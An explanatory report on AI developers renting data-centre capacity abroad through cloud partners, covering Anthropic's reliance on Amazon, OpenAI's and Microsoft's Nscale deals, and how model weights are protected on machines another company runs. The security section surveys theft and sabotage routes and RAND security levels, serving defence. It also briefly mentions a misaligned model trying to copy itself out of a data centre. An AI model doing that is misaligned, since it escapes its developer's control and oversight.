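# Building AI data centres in several countries through a cloud partner: security standards, legal conditions and concentration risks

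## What does it mean to build AI data centres abroad through a cloud partner?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They need data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. Most developers don't own enough data centres, so they rent the rest from cloud partners, companies that run computing capacity and sell the use of it. Some partners are large companies such as Amazon, and others, such as the British firm Nscale, specialise in AI. When a developer wants capacity in Germany, Japan or Australia, a partner may already have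 land, staff and permits there, and a single contract can cover several countries.

Most AI computing is still in the United States. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the American share of advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. American companies also run much of the computing in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and identifies American operators for 18% of them, which account for 48% of the total investment. These figures are rough because data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024 and about half the projects had no identifiable operator.

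During training, many thousands of chips adjust a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. To answer a request from Frankfurt, a developer must either put a copy of the weights on machines there or send the request to another place that has one. Each new country where the developer runs inference is therefore another place where the weights are stored.

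Cloud providers sell capacity by region, which is a group of data centres in one area offered as a single location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count of 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment for training. The provider manages its regions through a control plane, the software and staff accounts used to start machines, assign them to customers, install updates and shut them off. One control plane often spans many sites, so data centres a thousand kilometres apart can depend on the same software.

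The meaning of a figure for overseas capacity depends on how far along the project is. Announced capacity is a public plan, contracted capacity has a signed agreement, licensed capacity has government permission to export the chips, and operating capacity is already running models. In September 2026 the premier of Queensland announced that Anthropic had signed for its first Australian data centre, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*. Three weeks earlier, the planning application for that campus was still before the local council, according to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), so the capacity was contracted before the data centre was built.

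The other distinction is between a developer's total capacity and its overseas capacity, since a developer can have many suppliers at home but rely on one abroad. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, lists deals with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, with Fluidstack and with SpaceX. The only foreign capacity it mentions is inference in Asia and Europe, which comes through Amazon.

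### The layers of a site

A data centre is a stack of layers, and a different company may own each of them.

Land and power are the bottom layer. According to w.media, a cattle company owns the land at the Queensland campus, a Singapore firm named Zerra DC is the developer, and a separate project company filed the application. The plans include switching stations that the campus would own, fed from the nearby high-voltage grid. A landowner or grid company can delay a site or cut it off, but neither has access to the data.

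The building comes next, with its cooling, backup generators and guards. Its owner may be a specialist landlord or a group of investors. AirTrunk's *Empowering Australia's Digital Future* (2024) describes colocation, in which several companies lease space in one building to store and run their own hardware. Whoever runs the building decides who can enter the halls. Many people need access during construction. Epoch AI put the workforce at Abilene at around 3,000 in July 2025, drawn from several organisations, and noted that vetting them all is hard.

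The chips are the expensive layer. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and network links. One company can own the chips while another uses them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the group's directory of data centres, lists SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, as owner of the chips at that site in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic as the user. Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of these machines, so a technician who services them has physical access to hardware that holds the weights, even if extracting the weights would take more than simple tools.

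The layer above the chips is the cloud software, including the control plane. On rented machines, the cloud partner's administrators run this software. They can stop a developer's work, and how much of it they could read depends on technical protections such as encrypted memory. The model is the top layer. The developer owns the weights and decides when to replace them, but on rented machines the developer depends on every layer below.

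Richardson and colleagues explain that the country where a data centre stands, the country where its operator has headquarters and the countries of its users can all claim legal authority over it. Outsiders often can't tell which companies are involved. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group reads satellite images and permits, says that the deal between a developer and a cloud company for any given site is often secret.

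### Four ways to get the machines

A developer that rents cloud service pays to use machines in the provider's regions, alongside other customers. For example, Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia includes $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The developer needs little capital and can start quickly where machines are available, but it accepts the partner's chips, building and control plane as they are.

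A developer can also reserve a whole cluster. Under the Memphis deal, Anthropic uses all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, so no other customer shares the machines, but SpaceXAI still owns them. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes a contract at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial three months. If that is right, Anthropic could lose the whole cluster within months.

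An AI developer that leases a building takes on more of the stack itself. In July 2026 Anthropic took a 20-year lease on a campus in Kentucky from TeraWulf, an infrastructure company, for about 401 megawatts of computing load and $19 billion in rent, according to w.media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus developed by TeraWulf* (2026). TeraWulf plans to invest $3–4 billion in the site, and Anthropic will install the chips, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Epoch AI's cost model allows $26 billion for servers and networks per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), or roughly $10 billion for a site of this size, which is more than TeraWulf's planned investment. In August Anthropic agreed on a broader version of the lease with two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC. They will own a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, that will develop sites and lease them to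 Anthropic as anchor tenant, starting in the United States, Macquarie (2026) announced. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, describes Anthropic's part as paying the rent.

Finally, a developer can own the site and the chips. The obvious example is Google, which holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An owner doesn't depend on a cloud partner or a landlord, but still depends on the grid company and the host government. Ownership costs about $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model.

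| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Cloud partner or its landlord | Usually the cloud partner | Cloud partner, for many customers |
| Whole cluster | Cloud partner or its landlord | Usually the cloud partner | Cloud partner, for one customer |
| Leased building | Landlord | Usually the developer | Developer or a contractor |
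| Owned site | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A contract can fit more than one of these rows. A cloud company may rent the building in which it serves a developer, and a developer with a lease may hire a cloud company to run the machines. The phrase "through a cloud partner" fits best where the partner runs the machines, because the developer then relies on the partner's staff and software to reach its own model.

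### Why developers go abroad

Companies build data centres abroad partly because customers need them there. Anthropic said in its May announcement that business customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need infrastructure in their own region to meet data residency requirements. Data residency is a requirement or promise that data stay, or be processed, in a given country or region. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and OpenAI all market "sovereignty" products in response to this demand, which Stanford HAI surveyed in a brief.

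Speed of response is a weaker reason to build abroad than it sounds, because distance adds little to the time a model takes to write a long answer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes the usual case that inference is sensitive to delay, and that a site near its users improves performance and lowers the cost of moving data. Epoch AI calculates that a signal travelling through a cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second covers the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo in 50 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 words a second needs 10 seconds for a 1,000-word answer, so the round trip adds about 1%. Autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games may be exceptions, and a program that exchanges hundreds of short messages with a model incurs the delay every time.

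Scarce power at home is another reason to build abroad. Brookings reports that grid connections take years in parts of the United States, that some counties have banned new data centres and that state legislatures are considering statewide bans. Olivia Shen of the USSC, a research centre on the United States at the University of Sydney, cited local opposition and regulatory uncertainty as reasons for Anthropic to spread its computing beyond the United States.

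But most other rich countries are slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large operator needs from project approval to first operation:

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The Emirati figure excludes the effects of the war with Iran. On these figures, a developer that moved to Germany to escape an American queue would wait longer. Scarcity at home better explains building abroad if the developer is already taking every American site it can get and also wants a foreign site, even a slower one.

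Foreign governments also offer subsidies, and Gulf states bring investment capital, but the Carnegie model suggests these advantages are modest. For a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, a year's delay costs $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. Servers and networks make up some 70–80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour changes little. Carnegie calls its conclusions tentative because it worked mostly from public data. In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's 3.5% advantage over the United States. Winning customers who would not have bought without a local site could therefore easily matter more than any subsidy.

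### Why inference depends on place more than training does

The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, which favours one very large site. Splitting the run between sites adds network links that can fail, and Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years from the time of its analysis. No users are waiting for responses during training, so the developer can put the run wherever it finds enough power and acceptable security.

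Inference is easy to split across countries because each user's request is independent of the others. A developer can place copies of the model in a dozen countries and send each request to the appropriate one. The requests also carry customers' own material, such as patient records or bank files, which data residency rules cover. Because distance adds little delay, those rules probably limit where inference runs more than the need for speed does.

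Inference also has looser hardware requirements than training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it inefficient for training SpaceXAI's own model, Grok. Anthropic uses it for inference instead. But the two kinds of work overlap, because developers also run inference for research on new models. Brookings groups that research use with training when it weighs the risks of a foreign site. The label "inference only" therefore doesn't show whether a site serves customers or the developer's own researchers.

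### From megawatts to chips

Companies usually state the size of a site in megawatts, and the Memphis deal offers a rough way to convert that into a number of chips. Anthropic announced more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. The Queensland campus could reach 2.16 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million GPUs at that rate.

Both parts of that calculation need checking. The 2.16 gigawatts come from an engineering report on six buildings, but the application covers only four, which total 1.44 gigawatts. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* also treats the other two buildings as a possible addition. At the Memphis rate, 1.44 gigawatts would power about a million GPUs.

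The estimated number of GPUs also depends on whether a power figure covers only IT equipment or the whole facility. IT power feeds the servers and networks, while total facility power also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For recent Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own draw by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for the facility, or 2.44 in all. The Queensland figures are IT power, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic's 300 megawatts are too, so the two are comparable. If 2.16 gigawatts were the total for the facility, the estimate would drop from 1.5 million GPUs to 1.1 million.

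Power per chip changes more with newer chips. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 1 shows 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips at 278 megawatts, again about 1.4 kilowatts each. The 30,000 newer B200s added 62 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Tom's Hardware reported a rating of 2.3 kilowatts for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, on its own. Applying Epoch AI's multipliers to that rating gives 4.0 kilowatts of IT power. The industry site Hashrate Index gives a rougher figure of 190–230 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, which works out at 3.0–3.6 kilowatts per chip after adding the other IT equipment.

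| Chip | IT power per GPU | GPUs at 1.44 GW | GPUs at 2.16 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.4 kW | 1.0 million | 1.5 million |
| B200 | 2.1 kW | 0.7 million | 1.0 million |
| Rubin | 3.0–4.0 kW | 0.4–0.5 million | 0.5–0.7 million |

A campus that opens in 2027 will presumably hold newer chips, so 1.5 million is best read as a count of older ones. A smaller number of newer chips could provide as much computing. The B200s at Colossus 1 added as much peak arithmetic as 76,000 H100s, and they deliver about 1.7 times as much per megawatt as the chips already there. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises a gain of up to 25 times for a later Blackwell system over the H100's generation, but that is the vendor's best case for serving particular open models, which depends on the links between chips as well as their arithmetic.

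## Which developers build in several countries at once, and how much rests on one partner?

Three companies have tried to get AI capacity in several countries largely through one supplier. Anthropic runs its Claude models for customers in Asia and Europe on Amazon's machines. OpenAI planned sites in Norway and Britain with Nscale and left both projects in April 2026. Microsoft, which is a cloud provider itself, rents from Nscale in Norway, Portugal and Texas. Of the three, Anthropic comes closest to depending on one cloud partner abroad, though it has since leased a very large campus in Australia from a different company.

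### Anthropic's overseas capacity at Amazon

In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year, on Amazon-designed Trainium chips. The agreement also "includes expansion of inference in Asia and Europe", which Amazon called "meaningful". Anthropic named no countries, dates or megawatts for this expansion, so the overseas share of the 5 gigawatts is unknown.

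The plan has become specific only in India. According to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), Anthropic announced on 5 October 2026 that it had started local inference there through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models. Indian organisations had asked for local processing because of the country's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and Anthropic had promised it in August. Unlike most of what the companies have announced abroad, this capacity is already operating, so copies of Claude's weights are now on machines in India.

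In a May post, Anthropic said it would add capacity in democracies that have laws and regulations suited to such large investments and a secure supply of hardware, network equipment and buildings. The democracy condition is fairly easy to apply. India and Australia meet it, and the Gulf monarchies, where OpenAI has a project that depends on American export licences, don't. The other two conditions are vaguer. Laws that support large investments could mean quick permits or strong protection against seizure, for example. The post doesn't list countries or give a test for choosing them, and Anthropic can change these conditions whenever it likes. It is also unclear whether they limit the regions where Amazon may offer Claude through Bedrock, or only the places where Anthropic itself pays for new capacity.

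Amazon is the only partner that Anthropic named for the Asian and European expansion, but other clouds sell Claude abroad too. In its April post, Anthropic advertises Claude on the three largest clouds (Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's), which all have regions in Asia and Europe. A bank in Frankfurt can therefore buy access to Claude from any of them, though the machines answering its requests may not be in Europe.

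### The Australian lease

Before 2026 Anthropic had worked only with cloud providers. In April 2026 it was recruiting people in London and Sydney to negotiate its own data centre leases, according to BeBeez's *Anthropic seeks data center leasing deals in Europe and Australia* (2026), a repost of a story from the trade publication DCD. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* listed Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin among the London job's markets.

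By July Anthropic wanted at least 1.4 gigawatts in Australia, with 1 gigawatt in use by the end of 2027. The Australian Financial Review reported these figures from a confidential tender, and 赵 relayed them in *Anthropic 斥资150亿美元赴澳“圈地” 1.4GW 算力，AI基建军备赛逃离美国本土瓶颈*. The same report put the cost at $15 billion, which is probably too little to include the chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, 1.4 gigawatts would cost about $36 billion for servers and networks and about $17 billion for everything else.

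The lease followed in September. Zerra DC, the Singapore developer, plans up to 2.16 gigawatts on farmland about 250 km from Brisbane, with the first capacity due in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. One of Reuters' sources said the site was for inference rather than training. Anthropic had earlier been interested in training models in Australia and had asked for changes to intellectual property law, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic заключила первое соглашение об аренде ИИ ЦОД в Австралии* (2026). Its plans seem to have narrowed to inference, at least for this campus.

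李 noted in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？* in September that the deal also needed approval from Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board. Either the board or the local council could still stop the campus.

Zerra, unlike Amazon, will be a landlord. It will arrange renewable power and pay for the grid connection. If Anthropic installs its own chips in Queensland, as it plans to do in Kentucky, and runs them itself, the campus won't depend on Amazon's control plane. If Anthropic hires a cloud company to run them, it will have a second cloud partner abroad.

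The lease could also result in Zerra housing more of Anthropic's overseas capacity than Amazon does. The four buildings in the planning application total 1.44 gigawatts, and Amazon would have to put 29% of the full 5 gigawatts outside the United States to match that. Zerra's buildings are still only planned, however, while Amazon already has machines in operation.

Anthropic is deliberately reducing its dependence on the large clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme in the company's share-sale prospectus called Anthropic Direct, under which partners secure land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases from them. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic says it is doing this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and might put their own computing needs first.

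### How much of Anthropic's total rests on Amazon?

Worldwide, Anthropic has several large suppliers, including Amazon. Anthropic's prospectus gives figures for the main agreements. The three minimums below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the SpaceXAI figure comes from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Type | Runs until |
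|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | $120.5 billion | Maximum | 2029 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum | June 2033 |

Anthropic's total commitments for computing and infrastructure were $895.4 billion on 2 November 2026. An amended filing eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Amazon's minimum is 12% of either total.

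That percentage is a weak measure of dependence because the total, as Zinner warns, combines minimum payments, contracts that either side can cancel, and amounts that depend on future delivery. Amazon's share of the minimum payments to the three big clouds is 40%. Measured in power, Amazon's share is about a third, if the 14.8 gigawatts that a ServerNews headline gives for eleven months of Anthropic's deals includes the full 5 gigawatts from Amazon.

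Amazon accounts for 12% of the money but a third of the power, probably because Anthropic's $110 billion minimum spend would not cover all 5 gigawatts. That minimum comes to $2.2 million per megawatt per year over ten years, compared with about $16 million under Anthropic's contract with Nscale in West Virginia ($45 billion for 460 megawatts over six years). Amazon's chips are cheaper, and the 5 gigawatts will arrive gradually. But even if only half the capacity were running on average over the decade, the minimum would work out to only about a quarter of Nscale's rate. Anthropic would presumably spend far more than $110 billion if it took everything on offer, so 12% understates how much it may come to rely on Amazon.

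Amazon is not Anthropic's only provider by any of these measures. Google's minimum is larger, and Anthropic expects to pay another $125–150 billion for capacity on Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, from Google and other suppliers. But in April Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", which suggests that some of its most important work runs there.

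The prospectus also describes software that spreads Anthropic's work over different chips and clouds, which Forlini says reduces the company's dependence on any one supplier. This should help less abroad than at home. A request that must stay in India can't move to a Google cluster in Texas, so the software is useful in India only if a second partner also has machines there.

### What happened to OpenAI's projects in Norway and Britain?

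In July 2025 Nscale announced Stargate Norway with OpenAI and Aker, a Norwegian investment company. The target was 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Nscale. By that autumn it had also announced Stargate UK with OpenAI and Nvidia, for customers who wanted their AI work kept in Britain. The two projects would have given OpenAI the same small cloud partner in both countries.

Early accounts of how this ended differ. In April 2026 DCD wrote that OpenAI had "pulled" both projects, while The Decoder described them as on hold. By September Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI had left, that Microsoft had taken over in Norway, and that Google planned to replace OpenAI in Britain, as relayed in 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*.

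The figures for Norway support the later account. The campus at Narvik, in the far north, has a planned capacity of 230 megawatts. Microsoft had already ordered about 52,000 GPUs there in 2025. On 14 April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027, and that Nscale would manage the project alone, without its joint venture with Aker.

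Nscale's plans for a British site with the same type of chip as Microsoft's first order imply about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, the first order would use about 113 megawatts, or half the campus's capacity. The 30,000 Rubin chips would need another 90–120 megawatts, at 3.0–4.0 kilowatts each. The two orders total roughly 200–230 megawatts, so Microsoft appears to have taken the remaining half of the campus with its second order.

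Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* linked a planned expansion of a further 290 megawatts at Narvik to Stargate Norway, and it is less clear what became of that part. A later report that still names OpenAI as a user at Narvik could be repeating the old plan, or it could mean that OpenAI will rent the machines from Microsoft. In that case, OpenAI's models would run on Nscale's hardware without any contract between the two companies.

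OpenAI gave up capacity that was planned but not yet running. The Rubin chips aren't due until 2027, and Nscale was still raising money for the site in May 2026, when banks committed $790 million, according to National Technology's *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*.

The British project is less settled than the Norwegian one, because Google only plans to step in, while Microsoft has signed an order in Norway. Stargate UK is a separate project from Nscale's campus at Loughton, north-east of London, which Nscale announced with Microsoft as the customer.

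OpenAI's Australian capacity comes through another company, the local data centre operator NextDC. DCD reported in April 2026 that the two had signed a memorandum of understanding for a US$4.5 billion site in Sydney. In September Reuters called it an offtake deal, which would normally commit OpenAI to taking the capacity. A memorandum usually binds neither side, so it is safer to treat Sydney as announced but not contracted. OpenAI therefore has no single cloud partner abroad, though it might have had one in Europe if the Nscale projects had gone ahead.

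### Microsoft's use of Nscale in four countries

Microsoft has its own cloud regions around the world, but it also rents capacity from smaller companies. In October 2025 it agreed a contract worth up to $24 billion with Nscale for about 200,000 GPUs in data centres in four countries, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Nscale gave a breakdown by site, but both companies have since changed the plans.

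| Site | First order | Power for the first order | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barstow, Texas | 104,000 GPUs | 234 MW | None announced |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 GPUs | About 113 MW (estimate) | 30,000 more GPUs, April 2026 |
| Loughton, Britain | 23,000 GPUs | 50 MW | Microsoft left, October 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 GPUs | About 20 MW | 66,000 more GPUs, by May 2026 |

The first orders totalled 191,600 GPUs, 46% of them for Europe. The Next Web (2026) reports the Portuguese addition. If the newer orders come on top of the older ones, Microsoft's planned European total with Nscale is now about 161,000 GPUs, not counting Loughton, up from 88,000 in the original contract. Nearly all of this is contracted capacity. The first Portuguese machines were due from early 2026, and Nscale planned most of the rest for 2027.

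Nscale planned to open its Loughton data centre in 2027 but learned that the site wouldn't have enough power until the 2030s, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Microsoft, the site's only publicly announced customer, withdrew in October 2026 and declined to comment. The power delay is the obvious explanation, but neither company has confirmed it. Nscale says it remains committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

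By September 2026, Microsoft's contracts with Nscale had grown to $43.8 billion, running until 2033. That is a huge sum for Nscale, which was founded in 2024, but a modest one for Microsoft, since Anthropic alone has promised to pay it at least $44.9 billion over roughly the same years. Microsoft also rents from Nscale's competitors, including CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company. Bloomberg estimates that Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue.

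### One small provider behind several large customers

Nscale's other big customer is Anthropic, which agreed in August 2026 to rent about 460 megawatts at a campus in West Virginia for six years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. The capacity is due to start at the end of 2027, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Although Nscale is British, the campus is in the United States, so it counts only towards Anthropic's worldwide total and not as overseas capacity. The capacity isn't secure yet, because Nscale still had no committed financing for the project in November, according to Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*.

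Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March but withdrew in the summer, before Anthropic became involved. Microsoft replaced OpenAI in Norway, and Google may do the same in Britain. Because the same few companies keep replacing one another at Nscale's sites, Nscale is less vulnerable to losing any one of them. However, a failure at Nscale could disrupt several competitors' plans at once.

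The dependence is greater on Nscale's side. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its $103.4 billion in contracts. Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026). In the first half of 2026, one customer, which Nscale didn't name, provided 52% of revenue.

Little of this capacity is running. At the end of August 2026, $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion, or 2.5%, was in active contracts. Nscale's revenue also suggests a much lower capacity than the 831 megawatts "today" reported in The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Nscale took in a little over $100 million in its latest quarter, which would pay for about 25 megawatts at the price per megawatt in the Anthropic contract. Older chips probably rent for less, so the true number may be higher, but it is unlikely to be close to 831. Computer Weekly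 describes 30 megawatts as operational at Glomfjord, another Norwegian site, a figure much closer to the revenue-based estimate.

Developers' contracts with their suppliers also don't show every dependence. Nscale said the Loughton machines would power Azure. If its other sites serve the same purpose, a developer that rents from Azure in Portugal or Norway could be using Nscale's hardware. Anthropic is a large Azure customer, so it might depend on Nscale abroad without a foreign contract with the company. To find out, it would have to ask Microsoft which company runs the machines in each region.

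### Dependence overseas and worldwide

Anthropic's inference expansion in Asia and Europe can fairly be described as relying on "a single cloud provider", but its capacity as a whole cannot. OpenAI and Microsoft do not rely on a single provider for either.

| Company | Main partner in the overseas deals | Dependence overseas | Dependence worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | High today: the only partner named for Asia and Europe, and the one used in India. Lower if the Zerra campus opens | Moderate: 12% of all commitments, 40% of the minimums owed to the three big clouds, perhaps a third of the power |
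| OpenAI | Nscale, until April 2026 | None directly since it left Norway and Britain. Planned Sydney capacity is with NextDC | No direct contract announced since April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Nscale | Partial: contracts in Norway and Portugal, alongside Microsoft's own regions | Low: $43.8 billion of contracts until 2033, alongside its own data centres and other suppliers |

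## How can a model be protected on machines that another company runs?

Amazon runs the machines that answer Claude requests in India, so Anthropic has to protect its model weights in buildings where it doesn't employ the staff or provide the security. Any developer that rents inference capacity abroad has the same problem. Brookings divides the possible harm at a foreign site into theft, sabotage and covert access, which lets an intruder watch a model's work or manipulate it. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely or severe each one is.

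Once a thief has the weights, the developer can no longer restrict or monitor what the model does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins.

A saboteur can damage a model's work without stealing its weights. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes a test in which researchers changed one instruction in a widely used Nvidia library. The accuracy of image-recognition models fell from as much as 80% to almost zero, while response times hardly changed. The researchers ran the test on a workstation card rather than a data-centre chip, but they found the underlying driver flaw on other Nvidia GPUs too.

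The attacker could be an outsider, an employee of the partner or landlord, another customer, or the host government. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that a model's weights are exposed during ordinary inference because they stay in GPU memory in large unbroken blocks for as long as the service runs, and travel unencrypted from the main processor to the GPU. An attacker could start from another customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others), from another customer's GPU on the same fast internal network, or from the hardware itself.

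A host government could use any of these routes, because it can recruit or compel the people who work at the site. RAND warns that protecting weights is significantly harder for organisations based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A rented site in such a country would presumably be harder to protect too.

The model itself could also be a threat. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of a data centre as a kind of insider, but its first draft has no specific defences against such a model.

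Developers have secrets besides weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with research ideas, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inference site needs the weights and the code that runs them but not the developer's research plans, so keeping research at home limits what a breach abroad could expose.

### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. It then estimates the minimum measures for each level, which include those of all lower levels.

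| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, encrypted transport, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
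| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the lowest security level that covers insider threats. A developer worried about its partner's technicians therefore needs at least SL3 at the rented site, even if the locks and passwords at SL2 are good.

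SL4 and SL5 cover attacks by the same states but assume different levels of effort. The leading states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they give only a handful of operations the priority that SL5 assumes. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades.

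Experts interviewed by RAND largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The higher levels are therefore better read as informed guesses than as precise engineering limits.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the option of meeting SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms can't achieve it alone, because it requires secure isolated sites and help from counterintelligence services.

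The draft standard describes a network with no outside connections, meant for training and a developer's internal use. A foreign site that serves customers can't be isolated this way because customers have to connect to it. RAND makes an exception for models in production and recommends developing special hardware to protect them. Without that hardware, SL5 is a goal for research sites, and a commercial site in Frankfurt or Mumbai could realistically aim for SL4 at most.

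The lowest security level at any site matters more than the average, because every inference site holds the same weights and a thief can choose the easiest one to attack. If a developer protects its weights to SL4 in Texas but only to SL2 in another country, the weights have SL2 protection against theft.

### The path of the weights

Suppose a developer wants to run a 2-terabyte model at a rented site abroad. It encrypts the weights on its own machines, then sends them over an encrypted link, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The network companies along the route can't read the data, so at this stage the developer has to trust only its own staff and its encryption equipment. For links between SL5 facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They don't know whether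 even this would withstand an attack by a state on a long-distance link. If it wouldn't, couriers might have to carry the weights on encrypted drives.

The encrypted model file sits on the partner's disks, where it is useless without the key. Cloud providers offer to store keys for their customers, but a developer that accepts has to trust the partner with the key as well as the file. If the developer keeps the key on its own server in its home country, someone who steals the partner's disks cannot read the file.

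The foreign machines can't run the model without the key, which the developer should release only to machines in a known state. The developer can check that state through attestation. When a machine starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that needs two attestation reports, one from the main processor and one from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its own encrypted connections only after both reports pass.

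At this step the developer has to trust the chip makers, because attestation relies on their signatures. It also has to trust its own code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation shows which code a machine loaded but can't show that the code is correct. Amazon is both the chip designer and the cloud partner for Trainium, so an attestation from a Trainium chip would amount to Amazon vouching for its own machine.

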